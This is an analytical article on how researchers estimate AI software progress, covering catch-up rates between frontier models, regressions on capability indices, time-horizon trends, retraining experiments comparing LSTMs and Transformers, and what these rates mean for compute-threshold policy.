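Differences between companies can look like progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues point out that carelessly treating this difference as a month of progress gives an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times, a year. More likely, OpenAI was already more efficient than xAI. When Scher included the less certain compute estimates, including Grok 4's, the line at level 50 implied an improvement of more than 10^16 times a year.

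The steep line at level 45 has a similar cause. It starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same level with much less compute. Software did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. If the two models had been released in the opposite order, Grok 3 would not have been on the line.

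Missing data can make this worse. OpenAI's o1 reached the level of Grok 3 earlier and plausibly with less compute, but it was left out because no estimate of its training compute was good enough. Errors in the estimates can also distort the result, since the method always selects the model with the lowest figure. Underestimating one model's compute by a factor of ten is likely to put that model on the line, whereas an equally large overestimate for a later model usually has no effect. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of small models.

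The compute figures mostly cover pre-training alone. Scher thinks post-training added less than 10% for the vast majority of the models, with exceptions such as Grok 4. This assumption was reasonable for models from 2023, but it becomes less safe as developers put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. If a new model's advantage comes from uncounted post-training compute, the method wrongly attributes that advantage to better software. The Epoch AI essay notes that there is too little public data on post-training compute to correct for this.

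Running compute is harder to account for because the right method depends on what the measure is for. Scher used each reasoning model's score at its highest level of effort. This makes sense for someone who worries about a dangerous capability and does not care whether using it costs one dollar or fifty. Scher cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A business that runs a model millions of times, however, may save no money by using one that is cheap to train but writes ten times as much text.

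Newer models may also score better because their developers prepared them for the tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which AI companies report their results with benchmarks on which they do not. They used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that companies report, but a random split of the benchmarks could easily have produced a difference that large.

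Even if the difference is real, it is too small to explain the high rates. With the Llama slopes, 0.12 units corresponds to about 1.8 to 2.7 times as much compute. If only the newer model had this advantage, a comparison over one year would overstate the saving by that factor, and a comparison over several years would spread the error across those years. But companies could be training for whole categories of tasks, such as programming problems with automatic checks, which would raise scores on both groups. The Artificial Analysis index had a related bias towards tasks in which a model uses software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023.

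### The dispute over Grok and Llama

Soon after Scher published the study, Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected in the comments that the result was mainly due to two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Both are widely seen as cases in which a company made up for inefficient methods with a huge amount of compute. Shah thought it would be better to report one rate for catching up with models like these and another for catching up with the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because an average of the two rates describes neither.

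Scher ran the analysis again without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44× a year and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that the original objection was wrong, but still thought the average had changed a lot for the removal of so few models, and suspected that Grok 3 alone caused the drop. The published slopes confirm this. Removing Grok 3 lowers the slope at level 45 from 4.48 to 3.52 orders of magnitude a year, which alone brings the weighted average down to 44×.

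Shah also objected that a method that gives 2× at one level and 30,000× at another is hard to trust, especially if the answer changes with choices that should not matter much. Scher replied that this spread is a reason to doubt any particular number, but that even the lower results were mostly above 3×. Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress, and found the rates of 16× to 26× at levels 30, 35 and 40 reasonable, if slightly high, as measures of the cost of reaching a benchmark score. They still disagreed about how far benchmark scores overstate real catch-up, given that later models are more likely to have been trained for the tests and to reason at length.

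The median is therefore the better summary of Scher's data. It does not depend on the weights, and one inefficient model at one level barely affects it. Almost a third of the weighted average of 57× comes from a single line that starts with Grok 3.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher and Shah also made forecasts that could have tested their views. Their reference point was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open model released on 29 September 2025. It scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Each predicted the least training compute that any model would use to reach a score of 65 by 29 September 2026.

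| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13× |

The central forecasts are surprisingly close, as Scher noted. Shah added that this target would tend to overstate true catch-up progress, so the two still disagreed about what a correct forecast would show.

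Neither forecast has a clear outcome, because Artificial Analysis later changed the index in a way that made a score of 65 much harder to reach. Version 4.0 replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered, and the top score on the new version was 51, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. By 6 August 2026, less than two months before the deadline, the top score had risen only to 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

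Revising the index can change a single model's score a lot. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from April, gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 52 at its highest reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 vs Qwen3.5 9B*, which uses version 4.3 of the index, gives the same model 31. Version 5 then introduced another set of tests. Globaia, whose website charts the progress of AI models, stopped using the index in November 2026 because only the newest models had scores on it.

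Epoch AI's capability index can avoid this problem by putting old and new benchmarks on one scale. It gives DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a score of 144 (Epoch AI, *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*). A fair substitute for the original question would be the least compute any model had needed to reach 144 by the end of September 2026. Answering it would require good compute estimates for the small models of 2026.

Small models have kept improving. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the index (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*), one point behind a new version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion parameters. But training compute also depends on the amount of training text. If Alibaba trained the model on as much text as Qwen2.5, 18 trillion tokens, it would have used about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is only slightly less than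 DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took and above both forecasters' intervals. Developers often use a lot of compute to train a small model because it costs less to run.

*AI software progress*, which lists Epoch AI's work on the subject up to September 2026, contains no direct comparison newer than the estimates in Epoch AI's February essay.

### Compute thresholds

Catch-up rates matter for policies that limit training compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a plan for states to ban training runs above a set amount of compute and to move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, cites rates of 3× to 60× a year and takes the upper figure from Scher. As software improves, states would have to keep lowering the limit, because a run below it could produce a model that used to require a run above it. Eventually a developer could train such a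 model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

How soon a dangerous capability can be trained within a compute limit depends heavily on the rate. Suppose the first model with the capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train and the limit is 10^24. At 3× a year, training it within the limit becomes possible after a little over four years. At 16× a year it takes 20 months, and at 60× less than 14 months. Scher's 80% interval of 2× to 200× corresponds to a range from more than six years down to about ten months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts write for governments, cites a 2024 study that gives only 2× to 6× a year. A government that planned on 6× would expect to have more than two and a half years.

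For this purpose, some of the distortions in the slope are part of what a government needs to know. If the first developer to reach a dangerous capability uses compute inefficiently, more efficient rivals may be able to match it within weeks using far less compute, without inventing anything. Rivals with access to the first model may also be able to do this by distilling it. Gains from training for a benchmark are different, because they don't bring anyone closer to the dangerous capability itself.

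The past rate may also be a poor guide to progress under a ban. Barnett argues that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require limits on research as well, which would slow software progress if states could enforce them. A ban on larger training runs would also stop the supply of better models from which to distil smaller ones. Both effects would give governments more time than they would have at the historical rates, but neither would help much if the research continued in secret.

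## Statistical models fitted to many systems

The direct comparisons use only the few models that set a record at some capability or budget. A statistical model can learn from the others too, because it estimates how much of every model's capability comes from compute and how much from better software. The simplest kind is a regression,

C = k ln F + Δb × t + constant

where C is capability, F is training compute and t is the release date in years. The coefficient k describes how much more capable a model is than others of the same age if its developer used more compute. The coefficient Δb describes how much more capable it is than models a year older that took the same compute, so it is the fixed-budget measure. As with parallel lines on the graph, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k) a year. One fit therefore gives both measures.

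Nobody observes software quality directly, so the fit counts any improvement that compute does not explain as software progress. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists define productivity growth, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines do not explain. The estimate of software progress therefore also includes the effects of anything else the equation leaves out, such as the extra running compute that reasoning models use.

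### Image classifiers

The 44-fold fall that Hernandez and Brown measured for AlexNet amounts to a halving every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected that the rate depends on the target chosen. Developers can reach an easy target with old methods and more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter less. Algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress when the target is so hard that old methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach it. They estimated halving times for five levels of accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test for image classifiers.

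| Target accuracy | Halving time | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.7 months | 250,000× |

The last row is not a reliable estimate of the rate of progress. The best models trained without additional data reached about 87%, so a target of 88% is at the edge of what the data cover, and the estimate depends on how much compute older methods would have needed to reach it. The choice of target affects the estimate much less between 60% and 84%.

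Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a target by fitting one equation to well over a hundred classifiers at all levels of accuracy. In the equation, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data. Each effective quantity rises with the physical quantity and with the date of publication. A model short of either compute or data therefore has low accuracy, however much it has of the other.

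In the compute curve, a year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159, slightly more than the 0.154 added by multiplying compute by 2.7 (an increase of one in its natural logarithm). Refitting the equation to many random resamples of the data gives a halving time of about nine months, or 2.5× a year. The 95% interval is wide, from 3.6 to 25 months (10× to 1.4× a year). There was no clear sign that algorithms also reduced the need for data.

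Erdil and Besiroglu found a faster rate than Hernandez and Brown, and they think this is partly because Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy as the target, which is easy to reach. An easy target cannot explain the whole difference, because Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time is still under eight months for 60% accuracy, which is below AlexNet's score of about 63%. They also suggest that retraining old models with modern software libraries hides some of the progress. But both studies count operations, and a faster library mostly performs the same operations in less time.

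They also estimated how much of the gain in accuracy came from algorithms, compute and data. Better algorithms add more when compute is plentiful, so each factor's share depends on the order in which one upgrades the three. They therefore used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order. Algorithms accounted for 25% to 70% of the improvement, depending on which two models are compared, and compute for 30% to 55%. These shares describe accuracy gained, so they are closer to the fixed-budget measure than the halving time is.

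### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended the approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well each model predicted the next token in standard collections of text, mostly from Wikipedia. A model's loss is lower the better it predicts. Their starting point was an established formula for the loss of a Transformer,

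L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data.

They then replaced N and D with effective parameters and effective data, which grow exponentially with the date even if the physical quantities stay the same. A model with a billion parameters in 2023 might perform like a 2015 model with several billion. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every eight months.

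The team compared around 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one language model at a time and testing how well each version predicted it. Their preferred version explains about 91% of the variation in the models left out. In that version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months. Sources give several intervals for this result, and the intervals mean different things.

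| Source of the interval | Halving time | 95% interval | As a yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Ten best equations combined | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 months | 2.9× (1.6× to 256×) |
| Abstract of the paper | about 8 months | about 5 to 14 months | 2.8× (1.8× to 5.3×) |
| Epoch AI's later calculation on updated data | about 8 months | about 2 to 20 months | 3× (1.5× to 64×) |

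People usually quote the interval in the abstract, which is close to the one from the preferred equation. That interval does not account for uncertainty about whether the equation is right. Combining the ten best equations includes some of that uncertainty and raises the upper end from about 6× a year to 256×. The Epoch AI essay on software progress gives the interval for updated data and mentions a bug in the original code that made little difference to the numbers. One of the wider intervals is more suitable for a forecaster who wants a range for the true rate.

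The estimate of total progress is more reliable than its division between data and parameters. In the fitted equation, most of the progress came from better use of data, but the Epoch AI essay reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of it to better use of parameters. The equation also cannot separate the effect of better data from that of algorithms that learn more from the same data.

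By the team's estimates, the Transformer brought a small gain on a fixed budget but a large reduction in the compute needed for a fixed capability. At a given size and amount of data, its reducible loss was about 4.6% lower than that of older designs. At the scale of 10^25 FLOP, an older design would have needed about 7.2 times as much compute to make up the difference (95% interval 3.3 to 46), which is equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The multiple is large because extra compute lowers the loss slowly.

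At the estimated rate, software would have become about 22,000 times as efficient from 2014 to 2023, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. The team observed no gain of even 10,000× in its data, partly because nobody trained the early designs with large amounts of compute. Using Shapley values, the team attributed only 5% to 40% of the improvement in loss to algorithms and the rest to scaling. The algorithmic share shrank over time, probably because developers began to scale up faster around 2018.

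Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper measures progress by how well models predict text such as Wikipedia, so it leaves out post-training. Post-training can make a model far better at mathematics or programming without improving those predictions.

### Estimates from the capability index

Ho and colleagues tried to fill this gap in 2025 with the capability index, which covers the finished models that people use. They estimated software progress in two stages. They first estimated k, the capability gained from extra compute, by comparing models that differ in size but share the same algorithms and data. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, met this condition, and the average k was 0.168.

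The second stage was to subtract k ln F from each model's capability, which leaves b, the quality of its software. Among models at the frontier of capability, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

Among the models with the highest b at each date, which are the most compute-efficient but not necessarily the most capable, the rate was about 9× a year. This need not equal the rate for frontier models, because a company may reach the frontier with a huge budget and average software. The frontier rate is better for measuring how the most capable models improved, while the rate for the most efficient models is better for estimating what a developer with the best available methods could do.

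The result depends heavily on which Llama family supplies k. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Family used for k | k | Fixed-budget gain, units a year | Yearly fall in compute, most capable models | Yearly fall in compute, most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5× (2 to 10) | 8× (6 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4× (1 to 10) | 4× (3 to 6) |
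| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20× (7 to 50) | 30× (20 to 40) |

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figures but found no good reason to exclude them. Adding distilled models brings in a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and only changes the central estimate from 6× to about 5×. The 6× estimate depends more on a slope from a dozen models, which all come from one company and are not typical of the frontier in 2025.

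Fitting a line to every model with a compute estimate avoids relying on so few, but it makes compute look more useful than it is, because newer models usually have both more compute and better software. This line has a slope of 0.22, and the estimated saving at the frontier falls to 2.7× a year. Ho and colleagues regard this estimate as biased downwards.

The regression at the start of this section is meant to solve this problem by including the release date. Using it, Ho and colleagues estimated that capability on a fixed budget rises by 0.37 units a year and that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 20 a year (95% interval 7 to 40). These estimates imply a k of about 0.12, roughly half the slope of the line fitted without release dates.

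| How k was found | k | Fixed-budget gain, units a year | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, ignoring date | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× |
| Within Llama families | 0.168 | 0.30 | 6× |
| Regression on compute and date | about 0.12 | 0.37 | 20× |

The regression is not clearly better than the other two methods, because compute rises with release date. If every developer's compute grew at exactly the same rate, the release date would determine the amount of compute, and any split of progress between compute and software would fit equally well. Real developers differ enough for the regression to find a best split, but a few unusual models can change it a lot. The family method is the most credible of the three, despite its small sample, because it estimates k without using the time trend.

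The table also suggests that the data determine the fixed-budget gain somewhat better than the compute saving. The highest estimate of the gain is less than twice the lowest, while the highest estimate of the saving is seven times the lowest, or three times if one compares their logarithms. The unit of capability remains arbitrary, however.

### Software's share of the time horizon

The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to METR's data translates the fixed-budget gain into a time horizon:

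horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

Raising C by 0.297 multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.297), which is about 3. If a developer kept training compute fixed for a year and improved only its software, its models' horizon would triple, doubling every 7.6 months. With compute growing as well, the horizon doubles about every four months. (The main text of the paper says five months, but the calculation in its footnote gives four.)

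The threefold increase in the horizon and the sixfold fall in compute are two measures of the same year of software progress. Across the three families, the fixed-budget gain ranges from about 0.1 to 0.5 units, which corresponds to horizon doubling times from almost two years down to four and a half months. The conversion also assumes that a unit of capability lengthens the horizon equally whether it comes from software or from compute. The formula provides no test of this assumption, because the models used to derive it differ in both software and compute.

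Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated software progress from the time horizon itself. They assumed that the horizon depends only on effective compute, so that

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of compute + growth of software efficiency)

with all three as natural-log rates. The number γ plays the role of k. They estimated it from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and got about 0.45, which means that ten times more compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer. The index formula and the average Llama slope together give 4.2 times.

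From γ and the growth rates of the horizon and of compute, the team calculated software progress of 1.27 a year, or about 3.5×, with a 95% interval from 1.9× to 37×. Unlike the 2024 estimate from loss on standard texts, this one includes the effects of post-training. But γ was estimated from only two model families, and the team inferred the horizon of most of these models from other benchmarks instead of measuring it.

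*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts this rate into software's share of progress. If training compute grows 4.5× a year (1.50 as a natural-log rate), software's share of the growth in the horizon is 1.27/(1.27 + 1.50), or 46%. The interval of Whitfill and colleagues gives a share of 31% to 71%. Using the 2024 estimate for software instead gives 40%, and the 2025 index gives 52%. Software's share of the improvement is therefore roughly half under three different measures of performance, though they share much of the same information on compute.

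The paper also gives METR's trend on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, on which the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days (95% interval 162 to 223) from 2019 to 2025, but has doubled every 131 days (107 to 161) since 2023. If software's share is 46%, it alone would double the horizon in about 14 months on the longer trend and a little over nine months on the recent one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had already reached the 16-hour limit of METR's earlier tasks, so the top of the recent trend is uncertain.

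Software's share has probably not stayed at 46%. Whitfill and colleagues estimated software progress over a period when the horizon doubled about every seven months, and its growth has since sped up. If compute has kept growing 4.5× a year since 2023 and γ is still 0.45, compute contributes as much as before and the whole acceleration counts as software progress. Software's share then rises to about 65%, and the implied fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability rises to about 16× a year. Part of that fall would not be a real reduction in compute, since reasoning models also use more compute when they run and more reinforcement learning, and the compute estimates capture little of either.

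Even with a correct share, a forecaster cannot tell what would happen if compute stopped growing. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, developers need compute for the experiments that produce better software, so halving compute growth also halves horizon growth. When they added human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they expected models to reach a one-month horizon in 2033, four years later than if the trend continued. They knew that their model rules out AI systems speeding up software research on their own. If AI labour can replace some of the experiments, software could keep improving faster than they predict.

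### Differences between companies

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified another weakness of the fits to many companies' models. The 2024 paper's equation lets software improve with time but assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. If developers with better software also tend to use more compute, or less, the fit does not correctly separate the effects of software and compute.

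A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the true k is 0.15 and frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year while compute grows 4.5×. The true saving is then about 9× a year. Now suppose a researcher estimates k by comparing two companies in the same year, one of which trained with ten times the compute of the other. The extra compute adds 0.35 units of capability.

| Software at the company with more compute | Capability gap | Estimated k | Estimated yearly fall in compute |
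|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 units better | 0.50 | 0.22 | 3× |
| Equally good | 0.35 | 0.15 | 9× |
| 0.10 units worse | 0.25 | 0.11 | 39× |

If the developer using more compute also has better software, the model attributes some of the software's benefit to compute and underestimates software progress, whereas it overestimates progress if that developer has worse software. The Epoch AI essay, whose author co-wrote the 2024 paper, calls this objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". According to the essay, the true growth rate might be as little as one-ninth of the paper's estimate, which would lengthen a halving time of 8.4 months to more than six years.

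The direction of the error in practice is unclear. Rich companies can hire the best researchers and run more experiments, which should give them better software. But Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B seem to be counterexamples, and a company with excellent methods may not need the largest training run. The balance may also have changed between 2012, when most language models came from small academic projects, and 2023.

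Mertens and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by allowing for lasting differences between companies. They estimated 7.5-fold shared progress over two and a half years, far less than a rate of 6× a year would produce. This is consistent with the other estimates being too high, but it is not a clean test because their benchmark and sample of models were different, and they count improvements that only one company has separately from shared progress. A fixed level for each company also does not capture differences among its own models, which they found to be large.

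Estimating the slope, k, from a single model family avoids Whitfill's problem, because every model in the family has the same software. The problem can recur in the second stage. If a company with better software takes the lead from one with poor software and a large budget, b jumps among the most capable models even though neither company invented anything that year.

### Changing slopes and a changing pace

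All these headline estimates assume that k is the same for old and new software. Cunningham and colleagues consider this assumption wrong because, in experiments, newer designs gained more from extra compute than older ones did. The fits do not show whether k is constant. In Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper, equations in which the effect of scale changed over time predicted held-out models almost as well as the preferred equation. Ho and colleagues chose constant exponents because these fitted slightly better and gave a single rate.

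Mertens and colleagues tested for a change more directly by letting the effect of compute differ between periods. The estimated effect was higher in every later period than in the first, by about a fifth in late 2023 and early 2024, but none of the increases was statistically significant. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a change large enough to matter. In the earlier example with a steeper line, an increase of a fifth turned a backward-looking factor of 10 into a forward-looking factor of 16.

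The line relating compute to capability may also bend. Whitfill and colleagues saw the benefit of extra compute level off among the largest models in their two families. This may be partly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had relatively little data for its size. The fit improved when the researchers corrected for this, and again when they allowed the line to bend. If returns to compute do diminish, fitting a straight line attributes too much of the progress at the frontier to compute and too little to software.

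The pace of progress has not been constant either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in the capability index accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month, with the frontier rising 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But growth in METR's time horizons sped up in 2024 too, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

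An average over both periods can hide a very large change in the estimated rate. With k at 0.168 and compute growing 4.5× a year throughout, compute accounts for 0.25 units a year. That leaves 0.10 units a year for software before April 2024 and 0.44 after, so the implied yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability rises from less than 2× to about 13×. The earlier rate is below nearly every published estimate, and the later one is close to Scher's median, which comes mostly from models released in 2024 and 2025. Studies may therefore disagree partly because they cover different years. A forecast for the late 2020s should give more weight to the recent rate, unless the gains from reasoning were a single jump.

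## Experiments that retrain old and new designs

Released models differ in design, data, developer and date, so it is hard to tell from the statistical fits what caused an improvement. In a controlled experiment, researchers train an old design and a new one on the same text, with budgets they choose, and change one feature at a time. Any difference in the result then comes from that feature or from chance, and repeating the runs shows how much chance affects the result. Researchers can also train a design that nobody would release today, at several sizes, to see how its disadvantage changes with compute. Large runs are expensive, so most of these experiments are tiny by commercial standards.

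### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 fit. They took a small modern Transformer with about 3.6 million parameters and replaced its improvements with older alternatives, one at a time. They trained every version on the same web text and retuned the learning rate for each, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. A modern Transformer reaches that loss with about 10^15 FLOP, one ten-billionth of the compute used in a 10^25 FLOP training run.

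| Change | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| Normalising the input of each layer instead of its output | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, two ways of updating the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of each token's position | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two functions used inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Different schedules for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05× |

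Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer with older versions of four components. Based on the results for each component separately, the modern Transformer should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Removing one component at a time therefore tends to exaggerate what each contributes.

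The gains at this scale are far too small to explain a factor of 22,000, even with generous allowances. In the first version of the paper, the entire change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer gave a 6.3× gain. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 60×.

### The Transformer's growing advantage

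Gundlach and colleagues next tested whether the missing gain appears at larger scales. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. The Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3× at about 10^15 FLOP to 26× at about 3 × 10^16, roughly 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. The modern and retro Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so almost all the scale dependence came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and very little from later refinements.

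To estimate the advantage at commercial scales, the researchers subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, from each loss. They then fitted a power law to each design's best results and extended both curves. At about 10^23 FLOP, the estimated total gain over an LSTM was more than 20,000×.

That total includes a second change whose value depends on scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended that developers with growing budgets put most of the extra compute into larger models and comparatively little into more training text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction without training any models. The gain is under tenfold for most budgets between 10^16 and 10^24 FLOP, and it grows at the upper end, where the split recommended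 in 2020 is further from optimal.

A revised version of the paper, from November 2026, changed several of the estimates.

| Efficiency gain over an LSTM | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| At about 10^15 FLOP | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| At about 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 26× | 29× |
| At the compute frontier of 2017 | 91× | 77× |
| At the compute frontier of 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP) | 6,930× | 3,360× |
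| Part of the 2023 gain due to the Transformer | 725× | 352× |
| Part due to the Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| Part that does not depend on scale | 2.6× | 2.6× |

On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for almost nine-tenths of the 2023 gain in both versions. Everything else they counted gives a combined gain of 2.6× from 2012 to 2023, or about 9% a year. Most of that comes from mixture-of-experts designs, for which they take a factor of about two from other papers.

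The revision also shows that the extrapolation is fragile, because the estimate for 2023 fell by half even though the gains measured at small scale rose slightly. The largest Transformer runs used about 10^18 FLOP, so reaching 10^23 means extending the curve by five orders of magnitude, which the Epoch AI essay on software progress calls heroic. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so their curve has to be extended by six. Between the two measured points, the advantage grows roughly as compute to the power 0.42. If the true power were 0.32, the advantage at 10^23 FLOP would be about 4.5 times smaller.

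In their sensitivity checks, Gundlach and colleagues got totals from 485× to 35,860× for 2023. Spread over 11 years, these are rates of 1.8× and 2.6× a year, with the revised central estimate at 2.1×. The experiment therefore leaves the total gain very uncertain but constrains the average yearly rate fairly well, provided that the curves keep their shape.

Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs. Better settings might considerably narrow the gap between large LSTMs and Transformers. Switching off dropout, a standard precaution against memorising the training text, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and note that plain gradient descent also looked hopeless for Transformers until other researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap.

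### The choice of reference

These results explain how the same series of mixture-of-experts models can improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers. Frontier training budgets have grown about 4.2-fold a year, and each increase widens the Transformer's lead over the LSTM, so this kind of progress would stop if budgets stopped growing. The 63% is a real saving for developers who would otherwise use an LSTM, but none have been in that position for years.

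Gundlach and colleagues' work supports a rate of about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023 for a developer at the frontier who would otherwise use an LSTM. Their paper *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives 1.58× a year over the same period for a developer with only 10^18 FLOP. Changes that help equally at every scale contributed 1.09×. None of these is obviously the right number for a forecast that starts from today's designs, because developers have already made the two large corrections and can't make them again.

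Whether progress depends on scale also matters for export controls on AI chips, which Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) address in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but helps little or even hurts at low compute. If most advances were compute-dependent, a country with few advanced chips would gain little from new algorithms.

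Gundlach and colleagues put the Transformer in the compute-dependent group and estimate its gain at 20× to 50×, using results from the 2017 paper that introduced it. On English-to-German translation, the smaller Transformer did better than a rival that used 23 times as much compute. On English-to-French, the larger one did about as well as a system that used 52 times as much. These runs took around 10^19 FLOP, far more than Gundlach and colleagues could use in their own experiments, so they are useful independent evidence that the gap keeps growing at larger scales. However, not all of the rivals were LSTMs.

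Sanderson and colleagues also trained small GPT-style models at two sizes. The compute-independent changes together saved up to 3.5× in compute. The compute-dependent changes made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about level with the baseline. This fits the expectation that they help more at larger scale, but neither model was big enough to show a benefit. The two teams disagree about mixture-of-experts designs. Sanderson and colleagues consider them compute-dependent and worth about 7×, whereas Gundlach and colleagues allow at most 2× at any scale.

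Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on chips would slow progress without stopping it. The numbers in both papers are consistent with this, but they suggest that the slowdown could be severe, because the largest gains have come from changes that need a lot of compute to work well.

### Training contests

Public contests provide a longer series of small experiments. The best known is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a language model of about 124 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. They try to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as quickly as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since the target and the hardware stay the same, the falling time is a fixed-capability measure. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026.

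| Date | Record time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| July 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds |
| May 2026 | 81 seconds |

The 2025 times come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and the last one comes from *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), which describes how three Yale students cut the time to 81.2 seconds. The time fell 33-fold in two years, or nearly 6× a year. But it fell 15-fold in the first eight months, and from January 2025 to May 2026 the rate was about 1.8× a year.

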